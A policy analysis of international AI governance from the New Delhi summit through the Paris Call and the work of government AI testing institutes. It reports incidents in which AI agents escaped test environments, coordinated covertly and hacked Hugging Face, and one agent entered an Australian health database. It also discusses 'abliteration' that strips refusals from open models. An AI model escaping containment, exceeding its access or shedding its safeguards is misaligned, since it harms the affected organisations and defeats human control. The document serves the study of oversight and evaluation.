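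The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to give more countries access to the basic resources for building AI. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs takes note of the Charter and describes it as voluntary and non-binding. Signing the declaration does not commit a country to the Charter's voluntary terms, which require a separate endorsement. Only 25 countries and international organisations had endorsed the Charter, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. More than three times as many signed the declaration.

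The Global AI Impact Commons gets the same verb but is much more concrete. It is an online collection of AI projects that have already helped particular groups, such as farmers, students or patients. Every entry follows a standard format covering results, partners, how the project measured its impact, and the money, technology and staff that another country would need to copy it. According to its entry, Adalat AI, a tool that Indian courts use, should transfer well to African countries that share India's common law tradition, and pilots there have begun. The common format is a modest technical framework, because officials can use it to compare projects on the same terms. But the collection contains only successes. Singh and colleagues sensibly suggest adding projects that failed or harmed their users, since a health ministry choosing a diagnostic tool needs to know about those too.

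The governments' phrase "recognize the development of" is accurate for the Trusted AI Commons, which was still a plan. DGA Group noted in late February that the platform had yet to launch publicly, and India released only a framework for it at the summit.

The signatories gave the guiding principles on resilience and efficiency the strongest wording, saying that they "would guide us" towards efficient AI systems. This is the closest they come to saying how a product will affect their own conduct. India is a good place to check whether it does, because other signatories are unlikely to turn the principles into rules if the host does not. The principles support measuring how efficiently AI uses energy and water. In one of the Carnegie essays, Adarsh Ranjan estimates that Indian data centres used 150 billion litres of water in 2025 and will use 358 billion by 2030. He argues that India should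 write sustainability conditions into its policy now, while companies are still planning the new centres, and points out that binding requirements do not yet exist.

### How many endorsed the declaration

Published counts of the declaration's signatories differ because governments kept signing after the summit and because some reports count organisations as countries. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the total as 88 on 21 February, and The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) broke this down into 86 countries and two organisations. Three days later, The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined.

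The latest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, also gives a total of 92 as of March 2026. Colombia seems to have joined last, since it is on the ministry's list but not among the 91 earlier endorsers.

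### Breadth and vagueness

The signatories include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The American signature was the most notable, because the United States and the United Kingdom had both refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the signature as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even as it opposes formal structures for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected global governance of AI in a speech at the New Delhi summit, so the United States would almost certainly have refused to sign a binding declaration.

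Voluntary wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The content had changed too. Singh and colleagues count six references to AI safety in the Paris statement and 15 in the Bletchley one. The UK had complained that the Paris text did too little about national security. The New Delhi text does less, saying only that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, so the UK's stated objection to Paris does not explain why it signed in New Delhi. American relations with India were also warming, and India joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative during the summit.

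China's signature is weaker evidence about the drafting. China had already signed the Bletchley text, which was mostly about safety, and DGA Group describes China's presence in New Delhi as limited.

According to DGA Group, the EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from certain products because it thought they duplicated UN mechanisms. A government can do both because the declaration only takes note of the products. This wording made it easier to collect signatures, but it also means that a signature is almost no evidence that a government supports the Charter or will contribute to either Commons.

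Critics thought the declaration gave up too much. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, found the operational details thin and wrote that the text did not address the concentration of computing power in a few countries and companies. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, said that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome left them out. The text is vague enough that even careful readers misread it. Nolan lists ethical safeguards and transparency among its ambitions, but the words "ethical" and "transparency" do not appear in the declaration.

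Singh and colleagues defend the summit on different grounds. India wanted governments to treat the spread of AI to poorer countries as a main subject of international cooperation, not something to consider after safety, and 92 endorsers accepted a text organised around that idea. It would be unfair to criticise the declaration for lacking thresholds for frontier models, which India did not set out to write. But the text is just as vague about access. In it, governments recognise the importance of affordable AI without promising any money or computing power or setting a date by which more countries should have either.

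The critics have the stronger argument. India could have kept the broad declaration and still asked more of the governments that wanted to do more. The Charter already had a smaller group of supporters. One more sentence in the declaration, inviting them to report on their progress at the next summit, would have given the Charter a deadline without requiring anything of the United States or China.

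Companies came closer to this than governments did. Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. South Centre writes that they are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima form. Outsiders therefore know where to look for the results, but the check is weak because the OECD does not judge the answers. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) adds that companies can choose their own evaluation tools and methods, so their results may be hard to compare.

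### Keeping the products alive between hosts

The summit series has no permanent secretariat, unlike the Hiroshima process, which the OECD keeps running between G7 presidencies. In New Delhi, an outside body, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), agreed to help with one product, the Trusted AI Commons. GPAI is an intergovernmental group that works through the OECD, and it met alongside the summit on 20 February. Its co-chairs, ministers from Singapore and South Korea, listed a contribution to the Commons among its planned projects, along with an expansion of the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (GPAI, 2026). The Commons could draw on that catalogue instead of starting its own collection from scratch, though running the platform would take more work than contributing to it.

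The Impact Commons needs a permanent home more urgently, because people are already meant to rely on it. Singh and colleagues warn that it could become "an unreliable archive" without stable funding and staff to check new entries and update old ones. An entry on a project that has since closed could mislead a government into buying the same tool.

Three months after the summit, South Centre was still urging governments to use the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue to put the outcomes into practice. Moving the products into the UN might address the EU's worry about duplication, but it would be harder to reconcile with the American position, and the Dialogue could not afford to run a platform. In New Delhi, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. Such a fund could pay for this work, but governments would first have to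 fill it with voluntary contributions.

Public evidence about the products is thin after spring 2026, and it is not clear which of them Switzerland will keep when it hosts the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the one after that. The declaration does not mention either host and contains no request for them to continue anything. Past hosts have mostly set new priorities of their own, and the summit titles have changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact". Singh and colleagues expect the attention to developing countries to outlast India's turn as host. A later host can keep that priority by putting it on the agenda, whereas maintaining a database requires funding.

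They also propose two tasks that would bring the series back to technical work. Switzerland could lead governments in defining what "secure" and "trustworthy" AI requires in practice, which the New Delhi declaration left open. Switzerland could also start talks on an international institution to audit AI models, similar to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. Few developing countries could afford to test models alone.

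The date of the Swiss summit may also matter. Soon after New Delhi, Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, reported speculation that the summit would move from February to July. With a July date, Swiss officials would know what governments had agreed at the UN Dialogue in May before finishing their own declaration. They could then give its working groups a more specific task than exploring ideas.

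## Political promises whose details are written later

In New Delhi, the working groups met before governments published their declaration. Companies and ministers had done the reverse in Seoul in May 2024, making promises about dangerous AI models and leaving the details for later. The Paris Call of November 2026 takes the same approach on a larger scale. Promising first is quick and gives drafters a direction, but the details still have to be written.

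### Two promises from Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each framework would set out the thresholds above which a risk was intolerable unless reduced, and what the company would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies agreed to seek input on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but each kept the final decision.

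Ministers made their own promise the following day, saying they planned to identify shared thresholds. The two promises had the same target date but were otherwise mostly different.

| | Companies' frameworks | Ministers' shared thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to write them | Each company | Nobody in particular |
| Who had to respond | Nobody | Nobody |
| By when | The summit in France | The summit in France, as a hope |
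| Result | 12 of 20 companies by March 2025 | No agreed set by January 2026 |

The count of 12 comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, so the promise prompted at most nine of the 12. A month after the French summit, eight signatories, including Mistral AI, IBM and Samsung, had not published a framework.

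Having a named author and a firm date probably helped the companies do better, but they also had a much easier job. A company can write its own policy without anyone else's consent, and companies that wrote theirs later could borrow from Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Ministers from 27 countries would have had to agree on a single set of numbers.

The frameworks that did appear were weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, scored all 12 against 65 risk-management criteria drawn from those industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would accept or specified what capability would make them pause development.

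The criteria demand far more than the Seoul commitments do, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its word. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because the companies had said they would stop if they could not keep a model's risks below their thresholds. If a company never specified that point, an outsider cannot tell when the promise applies.

Loose wording also makes it hard to settle whether a company has kept a promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaching the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of the safety testing only weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The signatories had promised "public transparency" without saying how soon after a release it was due, and they had not chosen anyone to decide such disputes.

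### What governments did in Paris in 2025

The French summit of February 2025 was the natural occasion for governments to take up both promises, but the signatories of its statement wrote only that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there", meaning at Bletchley and Seoul (CNW press-release service, 2025). They did not say which companies had kept their commitments or return to the ministers' thresholds. For follow-up on their own commitments, they looked forward to events such as a summit in Kigali and a forum on the ethics of AI in Thailand.

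France, the host, had changed the subject to making AI accessible and sustainable, which was the statement's main focus, so a government that cared most about thresholds had little reason to push for them there. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, a British spokesperson explained the UK's refusal to sign partly by saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The United States reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

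The ministers' promise lapsed without anyone cancelling it. The group that signed in Paris differed from the one that had met in Seoul, and the series has no secretariat to remind new hosts of unfinished work. A year later in New Delhi, 13 developers signed new commitments on usage data and on testing in more languages, but not on risk thresholds.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

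Governments returned to the subject after a series of alarming incidents. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Scientific Panel described the attack in a thematic brief published as the General Assembly opened in September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's general debate, up from five in 2022.

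On 21 September, more than 20 leaders published the appeal led by Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. France was not among them at the time, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month and used it to call a ministerial briefing on 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Also on 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

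The heads of the companies were more open to AI governance than one of the governments present, the United States. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". But according to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A week later, AI companies signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves, which Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) describes as "moral".

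The speakers at the Council made fairly specific requests. Comparing these with the Paris Call, which came less than seven weeks later, shows which ones it included. The left column draws on Xinhua's report of the meeting.

| Request on 23 September | Closest wording in the Paris Call |
|---|---|
| Altman: common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | A commitment to "establishing a common framework" |
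| Yoshua Bengio: a common definition of AI incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of work to align on classification |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic: ways for states to verify commitments | "Verification" in a list of shared priorities, but in none of the three commitments |
| Amodei: narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | A "particular focus" on reducing such misuse, with no ban |
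| Clément Delangue of Hugging Face: mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did | No equivalent |

Requests for common methods fared best. A ban or a duty to hand over records would have required governments to restrict somebody immediately, whereas a promise to develop standards postpones the argument over restrictions. Altman and Amodei, whose companies both signed in Paris, had also asked for common standards and incident reporting, so the general commitments required little of them that they had not already offered.

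### Who signed the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Around 50 people took part, many by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Macron therefore overstated the result when he wrote afterwards that the meeting had obtained commitments "from all" on independent evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers.

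Early reports give different lists. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day, names six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations. The latest official list, published by Government.nl on 10 November, has nine countries and nine companies:

- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
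- Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It drops the Japanese company Sakana AI, with no explanation in either list. It also leaves out the civil society supporters on the Canadian list, who include SaferAI, which had graded the companies' Seoul frameworks harshly, and Bengio's organisation LawZero. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, reported that eight countries were represented at the meeting, so some governments probably added their names without attending. The call remains open to others.

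The wording also changed. In the Canadian version, the signatories want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification to that list. The Canadian government may have published an earlier draft. Still, the text was changing until the day of signature, or very close to it, so technical staff had little time to examine it.

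Only five of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments. Google, Meta and Amazon had signed in Seoul and published frameworks, but they are not on the Paris list. Some of the new signatories do not obviously build frontier models. Synthesia makes AI video presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have built. The signatories did not define a frontier model, so a company could sign and later conclude that the promises for "developers of frontier models" did not apply to it.

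### The first commitment: a common framework for evaluation

Policymakers, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". The framework is meant to cover misuse for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that act with growing autonomy or escape human control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

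This is the largest drafting job in the Paris Call. Someone has to choose which existing frameworks to build on, and Jackson and colleagues had already found that companies' thresholds for the same danger could hardly be compared. Someone also has to write the tests, design the reporting format and decide what information is sensitive. A test for biological weapons risk, for example, may be dangerous to publish because an attacker could learn from the questions what to look for.

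The signatories gave this job to all three groups without making any one of them responsible for it. They "recognize the role" that the international network of government testing institutes can play in making methods and results comparable, but they do not ask the network for a draft. They also give no date for the framework or the repository. The repository "could encompass" testing protocols, benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests, which leaves open whether it will contain any results.

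A company can keep the publication promise while publishing very little. For example, a developer could run 20 tests for dangerous capabilities, decide that 18 of the results are sensitive, and publish the other two in the standard format. A useful framework would need rules on who decides which results are sensitive, and perhaps a confidential channel through which a testing institute could see the withheld ones.

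### The second commitment: responsibility and shutdown

The second commitment contains the strongest language in the Paris Call. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation.

Under the call, national authorities are to establish the standards or recognise someone else's, but they have no deadline and need not choose the same ones. Until the standards exist, a promise of strict compliance requires nothing. It is also unclear which authority would oversee an American company. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the call, but the US government, the natural overseer of how they train models and use them internally, did not. The governments that signed can set conditions for selling models in their own markets, but this gives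 them less insight into what a company does before release.

The promises specific to developers are more carefully hedged. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already gives an outside evaluator a few days' access before a release could argue that it doesn't have to change anything. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, gives a roughly accurate summary of the promise as permitting some independent testing.

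Shutdown is the most concrete of the new promises. Developers commit to build fail-safe mechanisms that can stop models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering those stages matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from test environments, so a rule limited to released products would not have applied to them. The promise does not specify when developers should use the mechanisms. An engineer who sees a model behaving strangely still needs to know what behaviour justifies a shutdown, who can order one and whether the company must tell a regulator afterwards.

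Models that anyone can download are harder to deal with, because the developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open models, and they do not propose a safeguard or ask anyone to find one. A stronger sentence would have been difficult to agree on with Mistral AI and Hugging Face among the signatories.

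Governments also took on a drafting task by recognising the need for legal frameworks that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Each legislature would have to write its own law, and legislatures would have to coordinate for a victim in one country to be able to claim against a developer in another.

### The third commitment: incidents and warnings

The third commitment is to share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but in the operative sentences they say only that they see value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements and in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would be useful and how much it should cover. Governments could honour this by discussing a mechanism and deciding that none is needed.

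The Australian case shows how much remains to be written. An alert system would need a definition of "serious incident" that settles whether the term covers an AI agent that reads a health statistics database but changes nothing, and a rule on whether the developer or the victim reports, and how soon. Governments would also have to decide whether a warning goes only to the affected country or to every country where the same agent is running. Existing arrangements for reporting cyberattacks already cover similar questions, and none of these requires new science. If asked, a small group of officials could probably draft a first version in a few months.

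Governments could end up with several different systems for reporting AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China, neither of which has signed the Paris Call. If those two countries classify incidents differently from the Paris Call's signatories, a developer might have to file one form for Washington and another for Paris, and officials would struggle to tell whether an alert from one system was about an event already recorded in the other.

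The promise on whistleblowers is firmer. Policymakers "commit to offer" secure and confidential channels for employees and others who have reasonable grounds to raise concerns about systemic risks. Each government can set up its own channel, so it is clear who must act. Protecting whistleblowers from legal or professional retaliation is harder, and an employee in California would depend mainly on American law. The signatories again set no deadline.

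### The missing risk limits

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) soon criticised the Paris Call as weak. Stanciuc reported the criticism under a summary line that included the words "no shared risk limits". In 2025, CeSIA had helped organise a campaign for governments to agree on red lines for AI, meaning uses and behaviours that no one may allow, by the end of 2026. The Paris Call came out less than two months before that deadline and didn't include any red lines.

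The gap weakens each of the three commitments. Companies could adopt the same test for hacking ability and report results in the same format, but one could still release a model that another would withhold. A shutdown mechanism has no agreed trigger. For incident reporting, the signatories want to hear about "material precursor signals of serious harm", but whether a signal is material depends on how much risk people will accept.

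The case for agreeing on a direction first rests partly on the state of the science, because a limit is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. If two laboratories test the same model and get different scores, a shared limit on that score would give a false sense of security, so it makes sense to agree on the tests before setting the limits. A short political text also suits a field where models change quickly, and a strict one would put off some signatories. Once the signatories have committed, their officials have a reason to work together.

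The Seoul commitments, which were general, give this argument some support. Companies that had no framework in May 2024 had one by the following spring. Jackson, Stelling and their colleagues could criticise the frameworks only because the companies had published them. If the commitments had required common numerical thresholds, fewer companies might well have signed, and there might well have been no frameworks to compare.

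But the need for broad support does not explain the Paris Call's vagueness well. The New Delhi declaration, which was even vaguer, had 92 endorsers, including the United States and China. Only nine countries have signed the Paris Call, and neither the United States nor China is among them. Its signatories gave up broad support to address a more demanding subject, but still did not agree on limits, which should have been easier in a smaller group. In their defence, the call is open to new signatories, and a hard limit could have deterred Japan or the United Kingdom, which signed late.

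The argument from science is also incomplete, because it explains why governments could not yet agree on the level of a threshold for, say, help with biological weapons, but not why they could not name the people who would propose one. The missing drafter is a more serious problem than the missing limits, since a group with a mandate and a deadline could set the limits later. The ministers' promise from Seoul shows that thresholds can go unwritten when no one is required to write them, even if everyone wants them. Enforcement is also unsettled, as Nichols points out, but there is little to enforce until the standards exist.

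### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

The next attempt may come through the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported on the evening of the Paris meeting that the UK wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the plan on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction.

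Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which makes him politically responsible for the plan at home.

The four subjects are listed without technical detail. The middle two overlap heavily with the Paris Call and need the same documents: a definition of an incident, a reporting format, and rules on who may check a model and what they may see. Human oversight also needs a definition, because "control" could mean approving each action of an AI agent or being able to switch off 10,000 agents without being able to follow what they do. If leaders agree that humans must "always" be in control without specifying which meaning they intend, the companies will decide for them.

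The G20 would be a harder place to settle this than Paris was. Only four of the nine countries that signed the Paris Call (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) have their own seats in it. G20 leaders normally adopt texts by consensus, so the British government needs wording that the United States can accept, two months after Kratsios, speaking in the Security Council, warned against global governance. The result would probably be a more general text, but one agreed to by the countries where companies build most frontier models.

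*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Yet under the Paris Call, companies must strictly follow the safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. If national authorities wait for international principles, and the international texts leave the standards to national authorities, officials at each level have a reason to wait for the other. Britain could avoid this by recognising an existing standard without new legislation.

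As G20 host, Britain has more control over the timetable than most governments do. A G20 presidency lasts a year, and the host can commission papers from officials well before leaders meet. Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency this way to produce the Hiroshima code of conduct. If British officials want technical annexes ready for the leaders' summit, they would have to choose the drafters early in 2027.

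## How joint testing by government institutes produces common methods

The signatories of the Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models but did not choose anyone to write it. They name only one testing network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which government offices from nine countries and the European Union compare how they test AI models. The network ran three joint tests in 2024 and 2025 and published its first guidance on testing methods in July 2026.

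### From "safety" to "measurement"

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments released a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later in San Francisco, the institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its members as "technical organisations". The American fact sheet, NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, likewise presents the launch as a technical-level meeting.

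The network took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press noted that the new name omits "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

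By then the American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute. The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay, although the British announcement does not give that reason. The work changed less than the name, because the joint tests had been about measurement from the start.

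| Joint test | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | United States, UK, Singapore |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to about 700 prompts on five kinds of harm, in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated parts |
| Agents, July 2025 | Unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking exercises | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

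### A six-point error in the pilot

The pilot is the clearest example of how a small difference in method changes a score. In October and November 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly to test Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They chose public benchmarks on which they expected it to do well, because they wanted to compare methods rather than learn something new about the model.

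One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of mathematics problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the Singaporean and American teams even used the same eight examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 89.9 per cent correct for Singapore, 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the United States.

The teams exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together to find the cause. They traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write while reasoning, both of which were adjustable settings. A model that solves a problem but runs out of space, or writes the answer in a form the software does not expect, loses the mark. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

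The share of wrong answers in Singapore's test fell from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, so the team's test setup had caused more than 60 per cent of the model's apparent mistakes. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, slightly more than their published margins of error can explain. This may be because the British team had apparently used different worked examples.

The reading test, SQuAD2.0, produced a larger gap without anybody making a mistake. It includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether a model invents something. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. With four examples, the Singaporean team got 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, and its score was 82.7. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the model's answers are right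 with how many of the right answers it finds.)

If a law had set a threshold of 80 on this test, the model would have crossed it in Washington but not in London or Singapore. All three results are legitimate, because the American team measured what the model can do with careful prompting and the others measured something closer to ordinary use. Governments need to agree on which of these to measure before they can agree on a threshold. The teams addressed the problem by reporting a range of scores across different ways of prompting.

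### Testing in ten languages

In the pilot's remaining test, the model performed much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the American team had written all its worked examples in English. The network therefore focused its next exercise on language and presented the first results in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Every member except the United States took part.

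The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests, and institutes with speakers of each language graded the answers. Another AI model also graded them, because human grading is slow and developers increasingly automate it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English.

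The AI grader disagreed with the humans on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Most often, the model under test had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI grader had treated the warning as enough to make the answer safe. Scores in other languages were at most about 10 to 15 points below those in English, so the choice of grader can affect a score as much as the choice of language.

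An accurately translated prompt does not always test the same thing in another country. The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, found a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so it would not have been wrong for a model to help there. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* concludes that institutes should agree on grading criteria in advance and run joint tests on common software.

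### Testing agents

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested agents. An agent can take several steps and use tools such as email or a web browser, so graders must judge its steps as well as its final answer. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that started on a malicious request and then paused to ask for details. Human graders failed them for partly complying, while some AI graders passed them because the agents had not finished the task.

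On the tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, one agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases and the other in about 23 per cent. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The institutes treated the numbers as rough indications because there were 156 tasks per language and each was run only once.

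For the hacking strand, the UK, the EU and Australia began with identical settings and then changed one setting at a time. Small differences in method mostly did not matter here. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process added almost no successes. The choice of benchmark had by far the biggest influence.

The number of attempts affected whether testers found that a model could do a task at all, which is probably what a regulator would ask. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, a model given ten attempts at each solved 45 of them on some attempts but not others. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would miss some of those abilities, which an attacker could find by trying again.

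### From test results to guidance

The network turned these lessons into advice in two stages. The first was UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight areas of agreement and five open questions from the members' San Diego meeting. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose before testing and publish enough detail for others to repeat the test. They did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be.

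The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when it met in Seoul in July 2026, 20 months after the pilot. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. Much of its advice addresses errors from the joint tests.

- **Faulty software.** Evaluators should start with a small trial, keep complete logs, record every setting, and investigate if their score differs substantially from published ones. Singapore's 89.9 per cent would have prompted such a check.
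- **Different prompts.** Evaluators should always mark answers by the same rules. They may adapt prompts to each model if they want to find its best performance, but must document each change.
- **Tuning to the test.** An evaluator who keeps improving the prompts on the same questions ends up with an inflated score. The network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and reporting results only on the rest.
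- **Unreliable AI graders.** Evaluators should check a sample of the machine's marks against human ones.

The guidance covers only existing tests that software can score. It excludes evaluations of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, measures of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results. Evaluators need the excluded methods to study hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, the risks that most worry the signatories of the Paris Call. The network plans to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

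### Who has to read the results

No political body appears to be required to receive the network's work. The institutes choose their own projects, write up the results and set their own deadlines. The Seoul statement of intent gave them political encouragement, but they do not report to its signatories.

The network's audience has also shifted from ministers toward researchers. The institutes intended the pilot to inform the French summit of February 2025, and presented the language results in Paris during the summit. They published the agent tests to accompany a meeting held alongside a machine-learning conference in Vancouver, and later met alongside similar conferences in San Diego and Seoul, though they also planned to meet at the New Delhi summit. Researchers are better able than ministers to find mistakes in a method, but they cannot turn it into a rule.

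Results can still reach governments through the individual institutes. The EU's member is the European Commission's AI Office, which helped to run the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so evaluators in Europe have a practical reason to follow the network's advice. The American route is weaker because the executive order of June 2026 puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of early access to frontier models. Tanner and colleagues note that NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consultative role.

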